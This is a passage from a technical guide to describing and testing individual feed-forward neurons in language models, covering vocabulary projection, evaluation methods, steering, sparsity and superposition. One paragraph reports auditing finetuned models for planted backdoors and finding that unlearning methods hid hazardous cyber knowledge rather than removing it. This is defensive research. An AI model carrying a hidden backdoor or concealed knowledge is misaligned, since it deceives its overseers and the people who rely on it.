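| Negative | what the input vector disfavours | the bottom of the output vector's token list | the top of that list |

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it fits this form well. It promotes *negative* and *positive* when the text concerns polarity, and *until* and *waiting* when the text concerns waiting or delay.

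Other neurons need small changes to the form. If the gate and input vectors both detect the same concept, the description combines the context and the thing present into one condition. The "again" neuron needs an extra clause for its weak activations when both readings are negative, because it then promotes *again* instead of suppressing it. The *John* neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needs only one main clause, for its negative pole, because its gate is never open when its activation is positive.

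A description should also state its sign convention, because flipping the signs of both the input and output vectors swaps the two clauses. It should also give the range of activations it covers. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron whose strong activations concern the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones also cover other voyages and the steam engines of the period. "The *Titanic*" accurately describes the strong activations but is too narrow for the weak ones.

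### ROTATE's merged descriptions

Avrahamy and colleagues automated the first half of this form using ROTATE's vocabulary channels. They take the descriptions of the first 25 channels from w_gate and the first 25 from w_in, then split the w_in channels into two groups by skewness, which shows whether a channel's standout tokens raise or lower the input value. Gemini-2.0-Flash summarises the descriptions from one group together with all 25 gate descriptions in at most 50 words. Repeating this with the other group gives two descriptions per neuron, one for each pole.

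In a pilot on 20 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons, a language model chose between descriptions of the same neuron. Splitting the input channels made a clear difference.

| Channels in the description | Win rate, positive pole | Win rate, negative pole |
|---|---|---|
| All gate channels, input channels with the matching skew | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| All gate channels, all input channels | 35.0% | 37.5% |
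| Gate channels with positive skew, all input channels | 31.7% | not tested |

The pilot did not include a version that filtered the gate and input channels together. This leaves a possible source of error, because some gate channels close the gate. For example, one neuron's gate vector has a channel that dampens the neuron in contexts about school. If the summary includes this channel without indicating that it closes the gate, the description will list school among the contexts that activate the neuron.

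The split also assumes an open gate. In the "again" neuron, ROTATE's rule would assign an *again* channel from w_in to the negative pole, because *again* lowers the input value. But in the neuron's clearest examples, the gate and input values are both negative, so the activation is positive. The rule would therefore assign the channel to the wrong pole for these examples, and a researcher would notice only after sorting the texts by sign.

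### Comparing them with descriptions from example texts

Avrahamy and colleagues then compared the merged descriptions with two baselines on 150 random neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first baseline is the set of descriptions that Choi and colleagues published for every neuron in the model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Their system proposes several descriptions based on a neuron's strongest examples and scores each by how well another model can use it to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The automated description of the *John* neuron that never mentions *John* comes from this set. For the second baseline, Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote a description of up to 50 words based on 20 strong examples and the top and bottom tokens of w_gate and w_in.

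In each comparison, a judge model received two descriptions and one text that activates the neuron, and chose the description that better explained the activation. It judged every pair in both orders, and a description won only if the judge chose it both times.

ROTATE's descriptions did better than both baselines in nearly every setting. On moderately strong activations (ranks 100 to 500 in the sample), they won 63% to 69% of comparisons with Choi and colleagues' descriptions, their largest margin over that baseline. Against the second baseline, they roughly tied on the 100 strongest examples and did best on the moderate ones and on text from a different dataset. Avrahamy and colleagues say this is because the baselines rely on extreme examples. A neuron's weights are not tied to any range of activation, so a description based on them can include concepts that appear only at moderate levels.

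The judge's instructions may also have helped ROTATE. The judge had to choose a description if any one of its themes fit the text, and not penalise it for the others, which favours long lists. If each theme has a 10% chance of fitting a text, a description with seven independent themes has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) that at least one fits. ROTATE merges up to 50 channels, so its descriptions tend to be lists. Despite the 50-word limit, one published description runs to 60 words and covers topics including data pipelines, payments, alphabets and measurements of volume.

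Some of the published examples suggest that this matters. For neuron 6946 in layer 22, the text is a C++ function header. ROTATE's description and the second baseline's both begin by mentioning sleep, which is unrelated to the text. ROTATE's description also mentions bursting, hanging and code that filters arrays, and the judge chose it, presumably because of the code. Where the example texts had a clear theme, a short description could win. On a sentence about the English prose poem, the judge preferred Choi and colleagues' "references to poetic forms, styles, or innovation" to a ROTATE description about code, configuration files and word fragments.

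Three graduate students judged 50 of the comparisons, and the judge model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the judge applies the instructions as people would, but it doesn't test the instructions themselves, because the students followed the same ones. A stricter test would also count the texts that a description wrongly predicts will activate the neuron.

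The second baseline may have been weaker than necessary at the negative pole. In the pilot, a version written from example texts alone won 61.8% of its comparisons at that pole, against 47.1% for the version with token lists. Avrahamy and colleagues used the version with token lists for both poles because it included more evidence. The pilot covered only 20 neurons, so the difference could be due to chance.

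These descriptions cover only when a neuron activates. The summary is based on w_gate and w_in, its prompt is about what causes positive or negative activations, and the comparison tests only when the neuron activates. The neuron's effect on the residual stream can be quite different from what activates it. Neuron 6528 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it reads *ride*, *horse* and *donkey*, but when its activation is positive, it suppresses *ride* and promotes *mother* and *parent*. A description based on the reading vectors alone would probably be about riding and miss this effect.

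A researcher can complete the description by using skewness to assign the output vector's channels to the two clauses, as Avrahamy and colleagues did for neuron 9005. They did not test this method at scale.

### Grouping activations by their connections

Tigges and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire, define a neuron's role by its place in the network and treat similarity among the texts that activate it as secondary. They trace which earlier neurons drive an activation and which later neurons use its output, producing a small circuit for that activation. They then group a neuron's circuits into "modes", each representing one function. Research agents, language models that plan and run their own experiments, write a description of the neuron in ordinary language.

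Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had only a few modes. Tigges and colleagues describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

A mode can include texts that seem unrelated. For example, later layers could use the *John* neuron's output in the same way whether the text is about password cracking or the fourth Gospel. But the earlier neurons that activate it probably differ, so the number of modes depends partly on how much weight the grouping gives to what activates the neuron relative to how later layers use its output.

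In the written description, two modes at opposite poles already have separate clauses. If two modes share a pole and an output, one clause can list both contexts. If later layers use the output differently in the two modes, that clause should state both effects, because the neuron adds the same vector each time and only the surrounding context determines its effect.

### Three tests of when a neuron activates

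Tigges and colleagues gave each description to a judge model and asked whether the neuron would activate on a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This shows that the descriptions identify the right general subject, but they could still be too broad or too narrow, because random text is rarely about a closely related subject. For a neuron that activates on Colorado, "the western United States" could score almost as well as "Colorado" against random passages. Including passages about Utah and Wyoming would separate the two descriptions.

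A judge with 95% accuracy can also be wrong about most of the passages it flags if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages, and the neuron activates strongly on one passage in 1,000. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 inactive ones. The neuron would be strongly active on fewer than 2% of the flagged passages. A researcher who wants to use the description to search a corpus needs to measure this percentage directly.

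Simulation is a more demanding test. A model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation token by token, and these predictions replace the real activations. If the predictions are good, the language model containing the neuron should recover much of the performance it loses when the neuron is off. In Tigges and colleagues' test, the predictions restored 73% of the lost performance that could be restored. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that increase, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.0058.

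This score gives more weight to errors on tokens that later layers depend on, which a plain correlation between predicted and real activations does not do. But the result applies only to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found easiest to describe. A simulator can also score well without any information about what the neuron writes, because its predicted activation still multiplies the model's own output vector.

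In input synthesis, an agent uses the description to write texts that should activate the neuron. The best of these texts activated it more strongly than anything in the 10-billion-token corpus, which shows that the conditions in the description are enough to drive the neuron. The description could still be incomplete, because texts for one mode could produce the strongest activation even if the description leaves out another mode or the entire opposite pole. It could also be too narrow. If a neuron responds to all mountain states but the description mentions only Colorado, texts about Colorado would still activate it.

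The three tests therefore catch different mistakes. A description that is too broad should do badly in simulation and on near misses, while one that is too narrow should miss real activations in a random sample. Each test should score the positive and negative poles separately, since a good score at one pole can hide a poor one at the other.

### Testing what the neuron writes

The simplest test of the output clause is to remove the neuron on texts where the clause applies and check whether the named tokens become more or less likely as predicted. A researcher can test one pole at a time by setting only the positive or only the negative activations to zero. Removing a few other neurons from the same layer with similarly large activations shows how much change to expect from any removal.

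Log-odds are a better measure of these changes than probability. If the neuron adds 1 to a word's score relative to all other tokens, removing the neuron lowers a probability of 30% to about 14%, but lowers a probability of 98% only to about 95%. The log-odds fall by 1 in both cases, although the second change in probability looks negligible.

The description may still be right if removing the neuron doesn't change the model's answer, because other neurons may promote the same word. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. This is another reason the score is more informative than the answer.

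A researcher can also test the output half of the description separately by adding a × w_out to the residual stream, which bypasses the gate and input vectors. This should promote the tokens in the positive clause when a is set to the neuron's typical positive activation, and those in the negative clause when a is set to a typical negative activation. If adding the vector promotes the predicted tokens but removing the neuron has no effect, the description may be right about the neuron's output but wrong about the contexts in which it activates.

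The layer where the vector is added may matter less than expected. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes a vector's effect easier to study, but the neuron's own layer is still the best place to test a description of what the neuron normally does.

### A library of single-neuron pushes

The *Neuron Persona Library* applies this kind of test to all 442,368 feed-forward neurons of Qwen3-8B. It adds each neuron's output vector to the stream, once with each sign, and asks the model "Who are you?" The amount added is

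± α × r × w_out / (length of w_out)

where r is the typical length of the stream vector after that layer. The strength α starts at 1.25. If the reply is incoherent, the program tries 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and keeps the strongest coherent reply.

In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (about 4%), the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up. The library is searchable, so readers can quickly check whether a neuron's output vector has any obvious effect and whether that effect depends on the sign.

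The pushes are much larger than what a neuron normally adds. At a strength of 1.25, the added vector is 1.25 times as long as the stream vector. If the two are perpendicular, the new stream vector has a cosine of 1.25/√(1 + 1.25²), or 0.78, with the output vector, which therefore makes up most of the new stream. Even at a strength of 0.5, the cosine is 0.45. Replies at these strengths show what the model does when one direction dominates, which may differ from the effect of a normal activation. Replies for different neurons are also hard to compare directly because the neurons end up with different strengths.

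The library has several acknowledged limits. It uses a single prompt, and a neuron may behave differently on other prompts. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies change when the program groups the prompts into different batches. However, 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in a rerun with three batch layouts. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned the labels, and no human has checked them.

Pushing a neuron "up" means adding +w_out, but a neuron may write strongly only in the negative direction. Pushing up a neuron like the *John* neuron would show an effect that it almost never has in practice. A researcher should therefore check which pole occurs in example texts before using the reply to either an up or a down push as evidence.

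### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for practical safety work. For each task, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons from open-weight models. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors, used as steering vectors, changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neither use of the neurons required training or labels.

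The detector result is evidence only about descriptions of what activates a neuron, and the steering result only about descriptions of the neuron's effect. Neither result means that a randomly chosen neuron would have an accurate description, because a search through a model's hundreds of thousands of neurons can succeed even if only a small share of them have descriptions good enough for the task.

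Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. In models with deliberately planted problems, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger), this comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Finetuning reused functions that the neurons already had from pretraining, so descriptions written for the original model could remain useful for the finetuned one.

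A second case study examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The case study is a harder test of neuron descriptions than picking a detector, because the descriptions must help explain how a change in the model works.

### A worked record

The neuron in this record and all its numbers are invented. The neuron is in layer 27 of a 32-layer SwiGLU model, late enough for vocabulary projection to work on all three vectors.

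| Step | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fold in the gains and choose the sign | gate-input cosine 0.06 | too close to zero to choose the sign, so use the one that makes most strong activations positive |
| Compare the vectors | gate-output cosine 0.11, input-output cosine 0.58 | conditional enrichment, so the neuron strengthens what its input vector reads |
| Read the gate vector | favours *tablespoon*, *minced*, *preheat* | the context may be a recipe |
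| Read the input vector | favours *sugar*, *cake*, *frosting*; disfavours *garlic*, *broth*, *beef* | it separates sweet food from savoury |
| Read the output vector | favours *vanilla*, *cinnamon*; disfavours *garlic*, *pepper* | it writes flavourings |
| Find examples with an open gate | up to 14.1 on *teaspoon* in a cake recipe, down to −9.7 on *teaspoon* in a curry recipe | both poles need a clause |
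| Find examples with a negative gate value | never larger than 1.1 in size, with no clear theme | no extra clause, unless removal shows an effect |
| Explain the difference between the vectors | with the gate open, the input value is positive on 55% of tokens and negative on 45% | the gate provides a condition and the input provides content |

The first draft is "When the text is a recipe, the neuron promotes sweet flavourings if the food is sweet and savoury ones if it is savoury." To test it, the researcher writes four sets of texts: sweet recipes, savoury recipes, reviews of bakeries, and laboratory instructions that list quantities of chemicals. As the draft predicts, the neuron is active on both kinds of recipe, with opposite signs, and nearly inactive on the reviews. It is also nearly inactive on the laboratory instructions, but there the gate is open, with an average gate value of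 2.4, and the activation is small only because the input value is about 0.1. The gate therefore responds to instructions with measured quantities, not only to recipes.

The next tests measure how the neuron affects the model's output. Removing the neuron while the model reads cake recipes lowers the probability of *vanilla* after "1 teaspoon" from 31% to 24%. In curry recipes, removing it lowers the probability of *garlic* from 22% to 18%. Removing other neurons with similar activations changes these probabilities by less than one percentage point. Adding the output vector, scaled by a, while the model reads a plain bread recipe promotes *vanilla* when a is 14.1 and *garlic* when a is −9.7. Setting only the negative gate values to zero has no measurable effect on the probabilities of the flavourings, so the description doesn't need a third clause to cover those values.

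The final description reads: "When the text gives instructions with measured quantities and the food is sweet, the neuron activates positively, promoting sweet flavourings such as *vanilla* and suppressing savoury ones such as *garlic*. When the food in such instructions is savoury, the neuron activates negatively and does the reverse." The record should also give the sign convention, the corpus, and the smallest activation at which the researcher tested each clause.

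### Common errors and how to spot them

Some errors come from the tools. Cammarata looked into the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated uses and found that it was often detecting that *boat* would come next. The tool had missed this because it used only earlier text. Whether a researcher concludes that a neuron has one function or several also depends on how far into its weaker activations they look.

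| Error | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only the strongest positive examples | the negative activations are as large or larger, or the positive ones all have a negative gate value | sort the examples by sign combination |
| Mixing sign conventions | two sources describe opposite effects, or removal moves every token the wrong way | reverse w_in and w_out together and compare again |
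| Looking only at earlier text | the examples seem unrelated but share a next word | save the following tokens and the model's predictions |
| Describing the input and calling it the output | the neuron activates as described, but removal does not affect the named words | read w_out and test it separately |
| Listing too many themes | the description fits most active texts, and many inactive ones as well | test on near misses and drop themes that do not predict activation |
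| Generalising from extreme examples | the description fits the top 20 texts but fails at moderate activations | sample several ranges and state which ones the description covers |
| Treating a closed gate as an open one | the predicted sign is wrong on tokens with a negative gate value | add a clause for those tokens, or exclude them explicitly |
| Claiming that two conditions interact | texts with only one of them produce an equally large activation | test each condition alone |
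| Pushing too hard | the effect disappears at the neuron's normal activation | repeat the test with activations taken from real text |
| Relying on one dataset | scores fall on a second corpus | collect new examples there and revise the clauses |

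## Judging how much one neuron's description explains

A description that passes these tests still covers only one neuron out of several hundred thousand. In 2026, researchers disagreed sharply about how much such a description says about the model. Some hold that neurons are already good units for studying a network, while others hold that neurons are mixtures that researchers first have to take apart. The dispute is easier to follow if we separate three claims that people often run together:

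- a neuron activates for one reason
- a neuron writes one thing
- a model needs only a few neurons for any one prediction

Each claim can be true without the others. The *John* neuron writes one thing but activates for two unrelated reasons. A neuron that activated only on Colorado could still write a mixture of concepts. Even if every neuron had one reason to activate and wrote one thing, a model might need a hundred thousand of them at each token, so one description would explain very little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* combines the first two claims in its example of a neuron for "blue", which activates only on that word and can push the output towards or away from blue things.

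The main experiments also bear on different vectors.

| Experiment | Claim | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping about 100 neurons for a grammar task | few neurons are needed | all three together |
| Removing the weakest activations | few neurons are needed | gate and input vectors determine which neurons stay; the loss also depends on the output vectors |
| Auditing the texts that activate each pole | one reason to activate | gate and input vectors |
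| Counting the concepts a neuron adds at once | one thing written | output vector |
| Moving a neuron's output to another layer | the written meaning is stable | output vector |
| Changing neurons until the model gets a fact wrong | few neurons are needed | all three together |

### How many neurons one prediction needs

Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer *does* to *do*. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, left the neurons with the highest estimates unchanged and set every other neuron to its average activation over a dataset. About 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 preserved nearly all of the model's preference.

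Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits built from neuron activations. Earlier comparisons had favoured the learned features partly because they treated the entries of the layer's output vector as neurons. Circuits built from those entries needed to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from activations, which makes sense because each entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer.

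Arora and colleagues selected the circuit's 100 units from a pool several times larger than the model's neuron count, because they count the same neuron at two token positions as two units. The test sentences follow fixed templates, so the average activations preserve much of what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and the circuit only has to carry the difference between singular and plural.

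In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing method found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 of these by hand for their meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good causal evidence about the 23 neurons, but they are only 9% of the circuit and were the easiest to interpret. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

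One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. Rescaling it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of this kind. Its automated description, which is about the word *is* in statements about state capitals, covers when the neuron activates. Only the intervention showed that the neuron helps the model answer with a capital instead of a state.

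Both experiments start from a task that the researchers chose. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) instead searches for groups of neurons that recur across many prompts. In one example, the researchers kept a group of six neurons and four "always on" neurons, and removed all the other neurons in the same six layers. The model's predictions hardly changed, with a median KL divergence of 0.053 (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical). The other layers kept all their neurons, though, so the ten are enough only when combined with what those layers compute. Many prompts matched no such group, either because the model needs many neurons to process them or because the search missed the right ones.

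### Larger models need a smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity on general text, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, the router picks experts with a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping the 320 strongest and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, this would be an increase of 0.058, or about 6% higher perplexity. The result fits their finding that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Each neuron's activation is in one of those ranges on 6% of tokens, so an average token has about 6% of neurons with activations in those ranges, close to the 7.8% they kept.

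The 92.2% excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept rose from about 8% to 18%. These figures imply that the shared expert has about 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

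The same group repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 dense (without experts) and six mixture-of-experts. For each model, they found the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, though more neurons in total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
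|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The two trends are compatible because the total number of neurons grows faster than the share falls. In Gemma 3, the total grows 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.33 million. The share is the right measure for judging whether most neurons can be ignored at a given token. The number matters more to someone who wants to account for a prediction by reading descriptions, because 286,000 per token is far too many to read.

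This standard is much stricter than the one in the grammar task, because the remaining neurons have to preserve the model's predictions on all kinds of text. It may also become stricter as models grow. Larger models have lower losses, so a 2.9% increase is smaller in absolute terms, at 0.087 for a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 for a loss of 2.0. This could explain some of the growth in neuron numbers.

The published counts also depend on how the neurons are ranked. A ranking by activation alone depends partly on the arbitrary length of w_in. Multiplying each activation by the length of w_out would correct this. A better ranking might reach the same loss with fewer neurons, so the counts are best treated as upper limits on how many neurons a model needs.

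*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that larger models can generally do without a larger share of their activations. Within a layer, it finds that the product of the gate and input readings is usually sparser than either reading alone. For example, if the gate factor and the input value are each large on 20% of tokens, and the two are independent, both are large on only 4%. A neuron that rarely activates strongly can therefore have a gate that opens often, so its sparsity doesn't show that either reading vector detects something rare.

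### One reason to activate

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles mainly do one job, many of them with minor offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Earlier estimates were much lower. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, gave its median neuron 0 points out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI in the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. The criteria also changed, so the gap between 1.7% and 90% does not measure how much clearer neurons have become.

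One change is counting poles instead of neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Those two jobs may differ, and a study that pools both poles would then call the neuron polysemantic. Separating a gated neuron's poles is sensible, but the claim that 90% of poles have one main job is weaker than the claim that 90% of neurons have one meaning.

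Another question is what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters *iy*, later *diy*, and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain *iy*. Cammarata calls this spread to related patterns "recursive generalization" and argues that it explains most apparent polysemanticity. The history makes the combination less arbitrary, but to predict when the neuron activates, a description still has to list all three patterns, whether or not we call them one job.

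Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on such choices, especially on how far into the weak activations the auditor looks. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. That 97% could include neurons with several related functions, so it does not measure how many neurons have only one.

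*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests the effect of weak activations directly. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using features that are rarely active. The study measured how easily a judge could distinguish texts that activate a feature or neuron pole from other texts. On the strongest examples from one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron poles scored about as well as the transcoder features. When the examples came from the whole range of activation, the neurons' scores fell noticeably and the features' scores fell less. A neuron's weaker activations formed several clusters, each with its own theme.

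The evidence that a neuron activates for only one reason is therefore much better for strong activations than for weak ones. How much this matters depends on what the weak activations do. Tigges and colleagues argue that the model depends most on strong activations, and their 2.9% result supports this for ordinary text. But they also use double-negative activations, which are usually small, to restore the model's reasoning, so discarding weak activations may make neurons easier to describe while removing something the model needs.

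A neuron's description can also depend on the choice of texts. testingthewaters suggests testing neurons on gibberish, glitch tokens, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. This mainly affects claims about the gate and input vectors, because unfamiliar text can reveal new reasons for a neuron to activate. The output vector stays the same, although later layers may use it differently.

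In mixture-of-experts models, some of a neuron's apparent neatness comes from the router sorting tokens among experts, as inneratom-ai found in two such models. The effect may be smaller in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

Audits like Cammarata's also need a control group. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Their title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics appeared to detect a response to emotions in a dead salmon. An auditor could mix real poles with random combinations of neurons, without telling the judges which are which. If the judges found one main job in 60% of the random combinations, the 90% estimate for real poles would be much less impressive.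 The inneratom-ai group plans a labelling study of that estimate.

### One thing written

A gated neuron can write only in the direction of w_out or the opposite direction, but each direction may carry more than one concept. Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

Because of the words "at once", a neuron can add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative without counting towards the 1%. It can also activate for any number of unrelated reasons, as the *John* neuron shows. The finding is therefore about w_out and the sign of the activation, and it neither confirms nor contradicts Cammarata's estimate.

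The 1% also depends on which concepts count as unrelated. In Gemma-2-2B-it, the positive side of neuron 9005's output vector has separate vocabulary channels for *negative* and *positive*, for dashes, and for closing brackets in code. One reader might count these as a single theme about minus signs and program code, and another as three themes. The count also misses anything a neuron writes that the J-lens cannot show.

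Shone and Dunlap's second finding, that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, makes w_out more useful for tracing circuits. If representations changed a great deal from layer to layer, a researcher would have to translate a neuron's output before comparing it with the reading vectors of later neurons. Researchers had moved away from neurons partly because representations seemed to change between layers.

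Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether a direction has a fixed meaning. In one experiment, one trained steering vector pushed a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated one. This matters for neurons because a neuron adds the same vector at many strengths, always together with the outputs of other neurons. A description of a neuron's effect at an activation of 3 might be wrong at 12, and the combined effect of two neurons might not follow from correct descriptions of each.

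Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show how a network can respond to a direction, not how it usually responds to a neuron's output. A neuron's output is also normally much smaller than a steering vector, and the model responds more linearly to small changes. The experiments are still a good reason to test a neuron's output at several strengths taken from real text.

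Shone and Dunlap's third finding is that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. This supports the view that neurons are readable, but it counts against the idea that each fact depends on only a few of them. For example, the *John* neuron helps the model name the author of the fourth Gospel, but the model might still give the right answer without it. The neuron's description therefore explains only one contribution to the answer. To explain the whole answer, a researcher would also need to know how large that contribution is and which other neurons contribute.

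### Where superposition should occur

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, while a neuron can be polysemantic without that. Suppose two neurons represent two features, A and B, with activations of A + B and A − B. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because there are only two features in two dimensions. A different choice of axes would separate the features perfectly.

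Clean neurons are also compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the hidden units of feed-forward layers. The argument is about well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

One of Linsefors's four reasons is that the residual stream needs much more compression than the neuron activations, since each neuron has its own activation. In OLMo-7B, 352,256 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 86 neurons per dimension, so most of their output vectors have to overlap.

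A second reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If 40 unrelated features are active in a 4,096-dimensional stream, each with strength 1 and a random direction, a vector that reads some other feature picks up noise with a standard deviation of √(40/4,096), or about 0.10. With 1,000 active features, the noise is 0.49, about half the strength of a real signal. Overlap among the neurons would add more noise. The third reason is that correcting these errors would probably not be worthwhile.

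The last reason comes from an experiment with VPD, Goodfire's method for splitting a model's weights into subcomponents. VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. If these layers ran many more computations than they have neurons, we would expect VPD to find more subcomponents than neurons, unless it misses some.

If Linsefors is right, a neuron's activation can have a clear meaning even when its weight vectors look messy, because all three vectors read from or write to the crowded residual stream. This could be one reason some neurons with clear example texts have incoherent token lists.

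It also means that weights can suggest connections that the model doesn't use. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that the weights can strongly connect two components that are never active on the same text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between learned features that went unused across millions of tokens. A large dot product between one neuron's output vector and a later neuron's gate vector is therefore weak evidence of a circuit until a researcher has checked that both neurons are active on the same texts. Unlike Linsefors, the Anthropic study treats neurons as polysemantic, with each contributing to several features depending on the context.

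### What learned features add

The 2023 study of a one-layer model split the layer's activations into more features than it had neurons because the researchers believed the layer used superposition. The best recent evidence for learned features comes from fixed two-word phrases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested 1,500 of them. Classifiers based on neurons detected the phrases with an average score of 0.988 out of 1, but the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron almost never contained the phrase. Transcoder features chosen in the same way activated on the phrase in 75.6% of cases.

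The neurons therefore carry information about the phrases without being specific to them, so a high classification score is poor evidence for a neuron's description. The neurons of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases, perhaps because the model has many more neurons to specialise.

On 113 classification tasks covering broader concepts, neurons matched or beat the transcoder's learned features in all eight comparisons. Keeping only the most active neurons and training a linear map to correct the layer's output also kept the model's predictions closer to the original model's than replacing the layer with a transcoder did. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately, so some of what it captured made little difference to the predictions. Without the linear correction, the most active neurons gave poor predictions and reconstructed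 the layer's output less accurately than its average did.

Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. The study found them by comparing each feature's read direction to w_in + w_gate or w_in − w_gate, depending on the pole, and its write direction to w_out. In late layers, features whose read and write directions both matched the same neuron produced about half of all feature activations. These features also tended to reappear in a newly trained transcoder, while features without a matching neuron varied more between training runs.

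There were almost no such copies in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. The copies activated on a subset of the texts that activated the neurons, and only about a third as often. For a neuron in the second half of a model, a good description of its strong activations may therefore be close to what a transcoder would have learned. In early layers, or for something as specific as a fixed phrase, it makes sense to try learned features as well.
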